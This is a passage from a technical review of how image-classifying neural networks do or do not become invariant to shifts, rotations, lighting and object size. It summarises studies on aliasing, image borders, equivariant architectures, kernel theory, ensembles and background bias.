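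Three of their results support this argument. When they varied the size of the photograph on the background, the newer networks changed their labels about 10% of the time near the usual input size and about 30% of the time near 100 pixels. In a test that used only the cut-out procedure from training, they scored each photograph by its similarity to its ten nearest training images. The failure rate approached zero for the most typical photographs and 30% for the least typical. On CIFAR-10, augmenting the training data with resized pictures improved invariance mainly within the range of sizes used in training.

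Low confidence may explain part of the second result, because unusual photographs are also harder to classify, and a less confident label changes more easily. Azulay and Weiss checked this by using one network's confidence to predict failures in the others. Confidence did predict those failures, but apparently less well than similarity to the training images did.

Anti-aliased networks showed the same dependence. They changed their label about 15% of the time for small photographs on a background and up to 20% for atypical photographs. A CIFAR-10 network without striding was exactly invariant to shifts, even for image sizes it had not been trained on, and was about as accurate as a version with striding (around 80%). At the time, it required too much computation to use on full-size photographs.

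### Image borders reveal position

Even without striding, a convolutional network can encode an object's position. Near the edge of an image, a filter extends past the border, and most networks fill the missing positions with zeros. A filter that copies every pixel one place to the left, for example, gives no response to a bright pixel in the leftmost column but a full-strength response to one anywhere else. The maximum over the whole map therefore depends on whether the pixel was in that column.

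Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, show that this effect reaches far into the picture, because each further layer combines values from a wider area. They placed small photographs in the top left or bottom right of a black square, added wider and wider black borders around the square, and trained networks to tell the two positions apart. ResNet-18 could still tell them apart with a 128-pixel border. In a standard 224-pixel input, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so information about position is available everywhere in the image.

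Kayhan and van Gemert then tested whether a network would use position when it wasn't supposed to. The task was to say whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training pictures, the pairs with red on the left were near the top and the others near the bottom. On new pictures with the same arrangement, a network with ordinary zero-filled borders was 99.8% accurate. When they swapped top and bottom, its accuracy fell to 8.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network was mostly answering by height. The swapped pictures are counter-cue examples, and without them the network would have seemed to have learned left and right almost perfectly. Height in the frame is also a cue to distance, and the same mechanism lets a convolutional network use it.

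Kayhan and van Gemert's remedy widens the zero-filled border so that every weight of the filter passes over every pixel. The network then scored 89.7% on both sets of pictures. Wrapping the picture round at its edges also made the two scores equal, but at only 73.7%, because it places unrelated parts of the picture side by side. In ResNet-34, the wider border raised consistency under diagonal shifts from 87.6% to 90.1%, and adding Zhang's blurring raised it to 91.5%, so the two causes are at least partly separate. The remedy made ResNet-50 about 15% slower to train, and it isn't always desirable. Sofas tend to appear near the bottom of photographs and the sky near the top, so Kayhan and van Gemert accept that a network should use position where it truly distinguishes the classes.

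### Learning invariance to position

One-pixel shifts test precision strictly. A looser test is whether a network that has learned an object on one side of an image can recognise it on the other. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained seven convolutional networks on objects 50 pixels wide at the left edge of a 224-pixel black canvas, then tested them on the same objects across the whole canvas.

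Most networks trained from random weights failed away from the trained position, and several performed at chance. Only DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, did well on most of the image sets. Some of the older designs lack global average pooling and have a separate weight for every position in the last feature map, so nothing makes them treat positions alike. Adding global average pooling to one such design, VGG16, raised its accuracy across the canvas to about 98%. But ResNet-50 already has global average pooling and still failed, in a checkerboard pattern that suggests striding is the cause.

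Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better in every case. On handwritten letters, VGG16 reached 84% accuracy across the canvas with ImageNet pretraining and 5% without it, while chance is about 4%. Pretraining on ImageNet was not essential. After training on letters in all positions, VGG16 could learn digits in one position and recognise them elsewhere with 97% accuracy.

For the network to learn invariance, the first round of training had to show the same object in different positions. When Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed only two letters in each, the network was trained on every part of the canvas but recognised each letter only in its own area. When they showed some letters all over the canvas and kept others to one quarter of it, the network didn't fully extend its invariance to the restricted letters.

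Later training could also undo what a network had learned. Networks that recognised rendered objects anywhere with at least 95% accuracy dropped to about 80% after further training on the same objects in one place. To separate this loss from a failure to learn in the first place, Biscione and Bowers compared features directly:

I = (T − U) / (1 − U)

T is the average similarity between the features of an object in two positions, and U is the similarity between the features of different objects. Networks with random weights mostly scored below 0.2. After training on objects in all positions, they averaged 0.83 on new kinds of objects, but further training on objects in one position lowered the score.

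This seems to conflict with Azulay and Weiss, who found no sign that networks generalise from augmentation to a general invariance. But the two studies set different standards. Biscione and Bowers tested simple objects on a black background and counted a large improvement as success. With a score of 0.83, a one-pixel shift could easily still change some labels. Together, the results suggest that networks can learn to tolerate changes of position in new objects but don't learn exact invariance. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) also describes augmentation as improving robustness to small shifts without enforcing true invariance.

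### Current convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers begin by cutting a picture into patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, this is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Most vision transformers also add a code for each patch's position. Despite both features, after training they are often only slightly less stable than convolutional networks, or even more stable, as Gruver and colleagues also found in their survey of pretrained models.

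In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) compared several networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They moved the crop by one pixel, so that a column of pixels left the picture on one side and a new one entered on the other, as happens when a camera turns slightly. The table gives percentages. "Nearest image" means the other picture of the same class with the most similar network features.

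| Network | Accuracy | Same label after a random one-pixel shift | Same label after every one-pixel shift | Same nearest image after every one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T (newer convolutional, small) | 78.3 | 96.1 | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L (the same design, large) | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 65.6 |
| DINOv2 (transformer trained without labels) | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 62.4 |
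| OpenCLIP (vision-language model) | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 57.0 |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 74.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 89.8 |

(Shifman and Weiss measured OpenCLIP's accuracy by a different method, so that figure is not comparable with the others.)

A random shift changes about 2% of the labels from both the best convolutional network and DINOv2. This is an improvement on ResNet-50, but training on billions of images did not remove the problem. The features are much less stable than the labels, which matters to anyone using the features for another purpose. The alias-free network is the most stable, but its guarantee covers only shifts that wrap round at the edges, and it loses some stability when new scenery enters the picture.

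Shifman and Weiss also found a way to stabilise a network without retraining it. A fixed rule scores all the smaller crops of an image, and only the highest-scoring crop is passed to the network. After a small shift, the rule usually selects the same part of the scene, even if the scores are essentially random. With this method, the percentage of photographs for which DINOv2 kept its label under every one-pixel shift rose from 93.5% to 98.7%, while accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

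Transformers can be made alias-free too. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) started from XCiT, which combines convolution with attention, the step in which patches exchange information. They removed the position codes, blurred before each reduction in size, and kept a form of attention that compares whole feature maps and is therefore equivariant to shifts. In the small version of the network, consistency under wrap-around shifts rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy barely changed (82.0% to 81.8%). When an adversary chose the worst shift of up to six pixels, accuracy fell to 70.9% in the original and 81.3% in the new version. Training took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original, which helps explain why such designs remain uncommon.

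In their comparison with other transformers, the ranking also depends on the kind of shift. An ordinary vision transformer lost the most accuracy when the cut-out moved by whole pixels, but under shifts of a fraction of a pixel it did better than three hybrids with some built-in features of convolutional networks.

A newer model can depend more on position than its predecessor. *INSID3* (2026) compared DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, by matching a point in one picture to the patches of another. In DINOv3, patches at the same place in the frame as the point responded strongly whatever they showed. The effect was much weaker in DINOv2. Such a bias in the features need not affect a predictor trained on them. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a simple predictor marked out objects from DINOv2 features about equally well whether or not the picture had been shifted with wrap-around, with overlap scores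 of 0.760 and 0.762. With enough training data, the predictor apparently learned to ignore position. However, rotating the picture by quarter turns lowered the score to 0.456.

### Building in quarter turns: ConvNeXt-C4

Convolution gives no equivariance to rotation, but a designer can add it, and comparable designs exist for changes of size. Hölzl and colleagues' network from November 2026, ConvNeXt-C4, builds in the four quarter turns. It is a version of the convolutional network ConvNeXt that divides the features of each layer into four groups, one per orientation. Each filter exists in four rotated copies that share the same weights, so a filter for an upright edge also detects the edge lying on its side. A further step mixes the four groups:

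y[r] = Σₛ W[(s − r) mod 4] x[s]

where x[s] is the input group for orientation s and y[r] the output group for orientation r. The weights W depend only on the difference between two orientations. If the picture turns by 90 degrees, each map turns with it and the four groups move round by one place, but no information is lost.

After averaging over positions, the network has four lists of 192 numbers. The readout that passes them to the final classifier can be equivariant or invariant. The equivariant readout joins the lists in order, so the classifier can still distinguish the orientations. The invariant readout keeps only quantities that stay the same when the lists are shifted cyclically. It uses the power spectrum, which preserves more information than an average. For example, the values 3, 1, 0, 2 and 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 have the same average but different spectra.

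Hölzl and colleagues trained these networks from scratch on nine datasets. ConvNeXt-C4 with the equivariant readout had a sixth of the ordinary ConvNeXt's parameters, but was more accurate in all 27 paired runs, by an average of 10.26 percentage points. The gain was largest for photographs of aircraft (from 29% to 57%) and smallest for microscope slides of tissue (under 2 points). One might expect the reverse, since the slides have no natural orientation and the aircraft nearly always do. Of the 10.26 points, 4.97 came from keeping orientation information up to the classifier, which is the gap between the two readouts noted earlier. Adding rotated copies to the ordinary network's training data lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points. A transformer with the same symmetry built in was 10.54 points more accurate than a comparable one without it.

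The size of the training set predicted the gain better than the symmetry of the images did. Hölzl and colleagues fitted the line

gain = 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ N

where N is the number of training images. The gain reaches zero at about 267,000 images. This break-even point is a rough estimate, because it rests on nine datasets and is slightly larger than the biggest of them. The aircraft pictures also have a strong influence. Without them, the slope flattens from 9.72 to 6.23 points for each tenfold increase in data, which would move the break-even point to a larger number.

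The ranking reversed when both networks were pre-trained on ImageNet before training on each dataset, with ConvNeXt-C4 now 2.84 points less accurate on average. Pre-training helped the ordinary network most on the datasets where built-in equivariance had helped most, so pre-training and built-in equivariance seem to substitute for each other. ConvNeXt-C4's lower accuracy could be partly due to its having fewer parameters, since the two networks had equal widths but different parameter counts.

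Hölzl and colleagues also tested whether the classifier uses the orientation information that the equivariant readout preserves. The classifier has a separate block of weights Wᵣ for each orientation list zᵣ, and its scores are Σᵣ Wᵣzᵣ. They replaced all four blocks by their average W̄, which gives

W̄ (z₀ + z₁ + z₂ + z₃)

This sum does not change when the lists swap places, so the edited classifier is exactly invariant to quarter turns. The edit lowered accuracy by 9.19 points in networks trained from scratch and by 4.90 points after ImageNet pre-training. The trained classifiers were therefore using orientation, even though the correct label never depends on it. The drop probably overstates how much they depended on it, because nobody retrained the classifier after the edit. In networks trained from scratch, the invariant readout, which is in place from the start of training, lowered accuracy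 only about half as much.

These gains and losses are in accuracy, which is weak evidence of how invariant the networks are. Hölzl and colleagues measured invariance separately, as the share of predictions that stayed the same under quarter turns. The share was 69% for ConvNeXt-C4 with the equivariant readout and 66% for the ordinary network, a small difference compared with the gap in accuracy. The ordinary network trained on rotated copies kept 90% of its predictions but was the least accurate of the three. Its features were also poorly organised, since a linear rule could account for only 37% of their change under a quarter turn, compared with 96% for ConvNeXt-C4 and 28% for the ordinary network.

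## How the training images determine where invariance holds

A network trained on rotated digits usually learns to label those digits correctly at every angle. It could have learned that rotation does not change what a digit is, or it could have learned separately what each digit looks like at each angle. Both kinds of network would pass a test on images similar to the training set. Their results differ on images that were missing or scarce in training, such as those showing a new pose, a class with too few examples or a whole new type of picture. In most experiments with such gaps, the learned invariance was weaker for the missing or scarce images.

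### Classes with few training images

Many nuisance variables affect all classes alike. Dim light darkens a cat and a bus in much the same way, so invariance to lighting that a network learns from cats could in principle carry over to buses. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the expected KL divergence as a measure of invariance, tested in 2022 whether this happens when classes differ greatly in size. They started from Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed images until the largest class had 4,828, the tenth-largest about 48 and the smallest 5. They repeated this with 30 random orderings of the classes so that the results wouldn't depend on which characters were common.

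Each training set came in three versions: one with every picture rotated by a random angle, one with varied background brightness, and one with thicker or thinner strokes. Each picture was transformed only once, whereas data augmentation draws a new transformation every time a picture is used in training. A class with five pictures therefore had only five angles in the rotated version.

On new pictures, the networks were less invariant for smaller classes under all three transformations. Zhou and colleagues also tried a common remedy for unequal class sizes, in which the network trains normally at first and then on equal draws from every class. This made the networks more invariant at a given class size, but invariance still depended heavily on class size. Rebalancing shows the network the same five pictures more often but adds no new angles.

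A small class has fewer original characters and fewer transformations, and either could explain the result. In a control experiment, every class had the same number of original characters, and larger classes differed only in having more transformed versions of them. The trend was the same, so the main cause seems to be the variety of transformations within each class.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy was to learn the transformations from the large classes and apply them to the small ones. They trained a generator, a network that turns one picture into varied versions of it, without giving it the class labels. This favored learning changes that apply to any character. While training the classifier, they replaced some of the pictures from small classes with generated versions. They could leave the large classes alone, since the classifier already had good invariance on those and a flawed generated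 picture might do harm.

The method made classifiers more invariant on small classes. Combined with rebalancing, it also raised average per-class accuracy on datasets of traffic signs and small photographs with unequal class sizes. It worked for brightness and stroke thickness, but Zhou and colleagues did not attempt rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned it. The success with brightness and stroke thickness suggests that the large classes contained enough information about these transformations, and that ordinary training did not transfer it to the small classes.

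### One missing pose

The small classes in that experiment lacked many angles at once. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, removed just one angle from one class. They rotated every MNIST digit to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and trained networks on all eight angles for every class but one, which never appeared upright. If that class was 5, the network saw fives only at the seven other angles. A network that had learned that rotation doesn't matter should still recognise an upright five. Perin and Deny compare this to a child who has handled toys in every position but has only ever seen a wardrobe standing up. They repeated the test with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class.

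The experiment included a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. All three did about as well on new pictures of familiar digit-and-angle combinations as on the training set, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, which is known as grokking, but training for more than 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, didn't help.

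Adding more angles helped, and with enough of them the networks recognised the missing pose. But they may have done this without learning the general rule. When the angles are close together, a five turned slightly to the left or right looks almost the same as an upright five, so a network can succeed by relying on the training images at the nearest angles.

### The kernel argument

Perin and Deny explain these results with a theory of very wide networks. A network trained on squared error behaves like a kernel machine as its layers become infinitely wide. A kernel machine predicts the label of a new picture from its similarity to each training picture. The similarity function, or kernel, depends on the architecture and stays fixed during training.

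The simplified task uses one digit from each of two classes, each at N angles, with labels of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The 2N pictures can be arranged in a ring with the classes alternating. If the similarity of two pictures depends only on how many steps apart they are, the similarity matrix K is **circulant**, meaning each row is the row above shifted along by one place. Fourier analysis then gives one eigenvalue λ for each frequency. A large eigenvalue means that the kernel can easily produce labels that vary around the ring at that frequency. The lowest frequency corresponds to a constant label, and the highest corresponds to labels that alternate between +1 and −1, which is the correct labelling.

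Now remove one picture and predict its label from the rest. The size of the error is

ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩

where λ_N is the eigenvalue of the highest frequency and ⟨1/λ⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all 2N frequencies. Perin and Deny call this the **spectral error**. It follows from a standard result for leaving out one example: the error for picture i is entry i of K⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, where y is the list of labels. Alternating labels are an eigenvector of K, so K⁻¹y = y/λ_N, which gives the numerator. In a circulant matrix all diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are equal, and their value is ⟨1/λ⟩. The prediction is the correct label multiplied by 1 − ε, so a classifier gets the picture right if ε is below 1.

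The case of four pictures, two digits each shown upright and upside down, can be worked out by hand. Every picture has similarity 1 to itself, b to the same digit the other way up, and a to each picture of the other digit. The first row of K is (1, a, b, a), and the eigenvalues of K are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b, the last of which is λ_N.

Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, so that turning a digit over changes it more than replacing it with the other digit. The eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The numerator is 1/0.2 = 5, and the average of the four inverses is (0.38 + 1.67 + 1.67 + 5)/4 = 2.18. The error is 5/2.18 = 2.29. A missing picture with the label +1 would therefore get a prediction of 1 − 2.29 = −1.29, which is the wrong class. The table shows two ways to correct this:

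| Case | a (other digit) | b (same digit, turned) | λ_N | ⟨1/λ⟩ | Error ε | Prediction for a true +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.18 | 2.29 | −1.29 |
| Classes further apart | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Poses closer together | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5.44 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Separating the classes raises λ_N, which shrinks the numerator. Sampling the angles more densely brings the poses of a digit closer together, which makes some other eigenvalues very small and so raises the average in the denominator. These effects correspond to Perin and Deny's two conditions for success, which are that the classes are well separated and that the training set samples the transformation densely. Both conditions concern similarity as measured by the kernel, which may not match how similar the pictures look to a person.

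The other digit appears in every pose, but this does not help the kernel machine learn the effect of rotation. In the four-picture case, the pictures of that digit only shift the prediction towards the wrong label.

Real digits are not evenly spaced on a ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make the matrix circulant. They acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance. Even so, the spectral error closely followed the exact kernel predictions for pairs of digits at eight angles, and it qualitatively matched the behaviour of trained networks of ordinary width. They then extended the method to all ten classes, with 13 original digits in each. As they added angles, the predicted accuracy and the accuracy of a trained MLP rose similarly and gradually, with no sudden jump.

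Convolutional networks with global average pooling are a partial exception. If shifted pictures wrap around at the edges and the network has no striding, the kernel has the same values for all shifted copies of a picture. Some eigenvalues are then zero, the denominator becomes infinite and the error falls to zero. For rotation, the pooled network's errors were low but not zero, and the formula described them less well. Perin and Deny suggest that the network may benefit from small shapes that a digit and its rotated copies share.

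The theory's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed kernel. In a network of ordinary width, the similarities change during training, and pre-training can change them before the task begins. That may be why Biscione and Bowers' pre-trained networks could recognise new objects in unfamiliar positions. In terms of the example, pre-training on moving objects could have raised b.

### Whether invariance carries over to other kinds of picture

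Training on every class in every pose removes both gaps. The learned invariance could still fail on images unlike those in the training set, and two studies reached different conclusions about whether it does.

*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods for training five-layer MLPs on MNIST digits rotated by quarter turns. The first augmented the training data with rotated copies. The second built the invariance into the first layer by sharing weights between orientations and pooling over them. The third used augmentation and added a penalty whenever a rotation changed the class scores.

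Besides accuracy, they measured how much rotation changed the class scores, as half the squared distance between the scores before and after rotation. They also compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a decision, after turning the maps back to the same orientation. A similarity of 1 means that the network relied on the same parts of the digit at each angle.

| Training | Accuracy | Change in class scores | Saliency similarity |
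|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance built in | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotated copies only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotated copies and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The network trained on rotated copies alone was almost as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, but it relied on different parts of a digit at different angles. In the layer before the output, rotated versions of the same digit could be far apart and still fall in the region of the correct class. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that such a network learns a separate set of features for each orientation. The effect was weaker when the same comparison used three sideways shifts instead of rotations, with a saliency similarity of 0.57.

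They then blended the digits with clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST, in increasing proportions. For the network trained on rotated copies alone, the KL divergence between rotated and unrotated pictures rose rapidly, even when the blend contained only a little clothing. For the other two networks, it stayed low. But the penalty lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, and part of the stability of the networks trained with it came from being less sensitive to any change in the picture, not only to rotation.

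Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, viewed augmentation more favourably. A deep linear network has several layers but no non-linear steps between them, so it is equivalent to a single matrix. They proved that if such a network trains on squared error with every transformed copy of every picture, its best solution is the same as that of a network with built-in invariance. The proof covers transformations that leave the overall size of the pixel values unchanged, such as quarter turns. Every other solution where the gradient is zero is also invariant.

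In a linear network, this invariance extends to all pictures. Being invariant to a transformation g means that

W(x − g·x) = 0

for every picture x. Any picture is a weighted sum of the training pictures if these are varied enough. If the equation holds for each training picture, it therefore holds for the sum too, even when the sum is a photograph or random noise. A non-linear network has no such guarantee, because it can respond in one way to pictures near the training set and in another way elsewhere.

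Duan and Montúfar also trained small two-layer non-linear networks on 1,000 or 5,000 digits at all quarter turns. They measured the variance of each network's output over the four turns, relative to its average output. This relative variance did not rise significantly when they replaced test digits with random noise, so they describe the learned invariance as fairly robust. The networks were more invariant with more training images and with 7 units in the middle layer instead of 15.

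The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Moskalev and colleagues | Duan and Montúfar |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 5 | 2 |
| Number of weights | about 230,000 | about 1,400 or 3,100 |
| Training objective | cross-entropy (for class probabilities) | squared error |
| New pictures | digits blended with clothing | random noise |
| Score | average change in probabilities | median relative variance of outputs |

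Network size is a likely cause. A network with 230,000 weights has room for separate features at each orientation, while a network with 7 hidden units has to use the same units for all four. Duan and Montúfar's own comparison of 7 and 15 units also suggests that size matters.

The training objective may also matter. Squared error keeps the outputs close to their targets, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the score for the correct class grows. When scores are large, a modest change in them can greatly change the probabilities.

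The new pictures and the scores also made Duan and Montúfar's test easier to pass. A median does not reflect how badly the worst half of the pictures do. Samples of random noise also resemble one another, so a network might appear invariant because it gives nearly the same output for all of them. Kvinge and colleagues raised a similar concern about very unfamiliar pictures.

Neither study isolated all these factors, so the cause remains uncertain. But Gruver and colleagues found that full-size classifiers had larger equivariance errors on unfamiliar medical images, which agrees better with Moskalev and colleagues' findings. Invariance learned from augmentation therefore may not hold on a new type of image.

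### Averages over many networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights and whose outputs are averaged. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved that if infinitely wide networks each train on all transformed copies of the data, their average output is exactly equivariant for any input, including pictures unlike the training set. This holds at every stage of training, even though the individual networks are not equivariant.

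Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that the result doesn't require infinite width. It also holds for ordinary training on small random batches with random transformations. Their argument is based on symmetry and is easiest to follow for half turns:

1. Take a network and turn all its filters upside down. The resulting twin responds to an upside-down picture exactly as the original responds to the upright one.
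2. If the starting weights come from a symmetric random distribution, such as the usual bell curve, the original and the twin are equally likely starting points.
3. The training data contain each picture equally often both ways up, so training preserves this balance. At any later time, every possible network is as likely as its twin.
4. In the average, each network's preference for one orientation cancels against its twin's preference for the other.

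For example, a network might give the label "cat" a probability of 0.9 for an upright picture of a cat and 0.5 for the same picture upside down, while its twin does the reverse. Their average is 0.7 for both pictures.

The cancellation occurs only if the architecture can contain the turned twin. If a filter covers only some corners of its square, turning it produces a shape the network can't contain. Filters whose shape stays the same after a quarter turn, like the full squares in most convolutional networks, meet this condition for quarter turns.

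Experiments with finite ensembles came close to the theory. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees does not change its energy. On inputs far outside the training range, the predictions of individual networks varied across the four orientations by 82% of a typical energy, while the average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

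They also trained convolutional networks on clothing and tested them on digits. With augmentation but no ensemble, an average of 3.41 of a digit's four orientations received the same label as the unturned digit, counting the unturned digit itself. For an ensemble of 100 networks, the average was 3.85. Nordenfors and Flinth did a similar test with 1,000 small networks trained on digits. The scores were 3.97 on new digits and 3.89 on small photographs. With asymmetric filters and ordinary random starting weights, they fell to 3.91 and 3.66. The drop was expected, but these scores are still higher than the theory can fully explain.

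An ensemble needs many networks to be precisely invariant. According to Gerken and Kessel's bound, halving the deviation from the ideal average takes about four times as many networks. Invariance to rotation by any angle has another source of error, because no finite set of training angles covers every rotation. When Gerken and Kessel trained an ensemble on 16 evenly spaced angles, over 90% of random rotations left its label unchanged.

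These theorems are consistent with the results of Moskalev and colleagues, who tested single networks, because both theories predict that individual members lack the symmetry. An ensemble's average prediction can be invariant and still wrong, since the theorem also covers ensembles of untrained networks. Averaging also doesn't solve the problem of missing poses. If upright fives never appear in training, the data are no longer symmetric, and a network and its twin can develop differently.

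### Varying the light during training

A program can rotate any picture, but it can't correctly change the light in a photograph without knowing how each surface reflects light. For *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy* (2020), Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues therefore rendered their own scenes to study the effect of light. The experiment preceded the work on lightness described in the first section. Its networks had to identify the colour of a surface, which is a property of the surface and not of the light, so the task directly rewards constancy.

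Flachot and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to identify which of 1,600 standard paint colours, known as Munsell chips, was on the surface of an object. Each picture showed one of 2,115 shapes floating in a simple room with coloured patches on the back wall. One training set used 279 natural lights, some of them standard daylights and the rest measured in forests. The other had as many pictures but only one light, a standard daylight called D65. The researchers trained ten copies of the network on each set, and called those trained under varied light DeepCC and the others Deep65.

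Deep65 was trained under a single light, where each paint reflects one fixed colour. The colour reaching the camera was therefore a nearly perfect cue to the paint, and training did not require Deep65 to learn anything else. In DeepCC's training images, the same paint produced different colours under different lights, so DeepCC could only do well by using the rest of the scene to correct for the light.

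To compare the networks with people, Flachot and colleagues used the colour constancy index, whose standard form is

index = 1 − (distance from the chosen colour to the correct one) / (colour shift caused by the light)

They measured these distances in a colour space that approximates how different two colours look to people. If a new light shifts a surface's colour by 20 units and the network chooses a paint 5 units from the correct one, the index is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Complete constancy gives 1, and choosing the shifted colour gives 0. When the chosen colour lies on the line between the shifted colour and the true one, the index equals the Brunswik ratio. Errors in other directions also lower the index, so a value of 0.75 does not by itself prove partial tracking.

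The test used four lights that were absent from training. Two, one yellowish and one bluish, lay on the daylight range, the line of colours along which natural daylight varies. The other two, one reddish and one greenish, lay outside the colours of the training lights. DeepCC showed high constancy overall, but more under the yellowish and bluish lights. The simplest explanation is that the training lights covered the daylight range but not the direction across it. The size of the colour shift is unlikely to be the reason, because the four lights were equally spaced in colour. Some experiments with people have also found better constancy for daylight colours.

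The architecture seems to have had less effect on the level of constancy. Simple convolutional networks and ResNets both performed well, although their internal representations of colour differed.

DeepCC's constancy also depended on the scene around the object. Flachot and colleagues tested the networks on scenes without the coloured patches, scenes without any background, and scenes whose background was lit differently from the object. The last are counter-cue examples, because a network that estimates the light from the background should misclassify the paint. The networks' accuracy fell drastically as the useful cues disappeared.

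## Recognising objects when their size in the image changes

Most ImageNet photographs show a large object near the middle of the frame. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured this bias in *Corner Cases* using the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. For most classes, the box covers about half the area of the image on average. A square box of that size would be about 158 pixels wide in the standard 224-pixel input. The centres of the boxes cluster around the centre of the image and rarely lie in a corner.

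Classes differ in how large their objects appear and how far they are from the centre. Toyshops fill the most of the frame and balance beams the least, while volleyballs are the furthest off-centre. To find out how much the backgrounds alone reveal, Fatima and colleagues erased the objects, filled the holes with generated scenery and tested ConvNeXt-Base, a large convolutional network, on the edited pictures. It tended to do better on classes whose objects are normally small or off-centre, although the correlation was weak. A network trained on the unedited pictures gets few examples of small objects, and in those examples the background is often a useful substitute for the object.

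### Small objects on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds

Fatima and colleagues then built a test that varies the object's size separately from its surroundings:

1. They cut out the rectangle containing the object and filled the hole with generated background.
2. They resized the cut-out to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide. In a 224-pixel picture, these squares cover 6%, 14% and 25% of the area.
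3. They pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, either on the photograph's own filled-in background or on one from a randomly chosen photograph.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of two versions of ResNet-50. The number before each arrow is for the version trained without data augmentation, which scores 76.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The number after it is for the version trained with heavy augmentation, which scores 80.3%.

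| Object width | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 65.9 → 72.9 | 64.2 → 68.2 | 46.6 → 45.1 | 46.6 → 36.4 |
| 84 pixels | 56.5 → 65.7 | 52.5 → 58.5 | 28.4 → 33.3 | 27.4 → 20.0 |
| 56 pixels | 38.6 → 49.1 | 32.5 → 38.5 | 8.7 → 13.2 | 7.0 → 4.5 |

In the version without augmentation, with centred objects, the network kept 59% of its accuracy on the original backgrounds but only 19% on random ones when the object's width halved from 112 to 56 pixels. At any one size, the pasted object has the same pixels in both conditions, so a network that relied only on the object would score the same in both. The accuracy gap was 19 percentage points at 112 pixels and 30 points at 56, so the background mattered more as the object shrank. Testing only on the original backgrounds would have overstated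 the network's invariance to size, because some of its correct answers for small objects depended on the background.

The gap can reflect both how much the right background helps and how much a random one misleads. A random background comes from a photograph of something else and may point to that photograph's label, which makes the picture a counter-cue example. Fatima and colleagues made a harsher version of the test with backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-Base could often recognise without the object, such as gondolas and volleyballs. The pasted objects were mostly dogs. With centred objects 56 pixels wide, the network scored 57.4% on the original backgrounds and 8.2% on the misleading ones, compared with 59.6% on original backgrounds and 20.2% on random ones in the main test. Misleading context therefore accounts for part of the gap, and estimating the rest would require a plain background.

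Pasting adds other problems. A rectangular cut-out has visible edges, which probably stand out more on a random background, and making it square can distort the object's proportions. The cut-out also includes some of the original scenery. When Fatima and colleagues used automatic segmentation to cut along the object's outline instead, accuracy was even lower. They blame inaccurate outlines, especially for thin objects such as insects, but losing the familiar scenery may have contributed.

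Shrinking an object also removes detail, which could explain part of the drop from one size to the next, but not the difference between backgrounds at the same size. The control described earlier, in which the object is shrunk and then enlarged again, would help separate the effect of lost detail from the effect of size, but the experiment did not include it.

### What further training changed

The augmentation in the table combined random changes of colour and shape, erased patches and blends of different pictures. It raised accuracy on the original backgrounds at every size, and on random backgrounds for centred objects of 56 and 84 pixels. For objects in the corner of a random background, it lowered accuracy at every size, by as much as 10 points at 112 pixels. For the smallest centred objects, it also widened the accuracy gap between original and random backgrounds from 30 to 36 points.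 The higher accuracy on small objects therefore came partly from better use of context.

Training on the missing combinations worked much better. Another ResNet-50 scored 45.8% on centred 56-pixel objects with their own background and 11.8% with a random one. Fatima and colleagues trained it further on equal numbers of pictures from all twelve combinations of size, position and background. Its scores rose to 62.3% and 54.6%, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 8. When the extra training included only the larger objects on their own backgrounds, the network did worst on small objects with random backgrounds.

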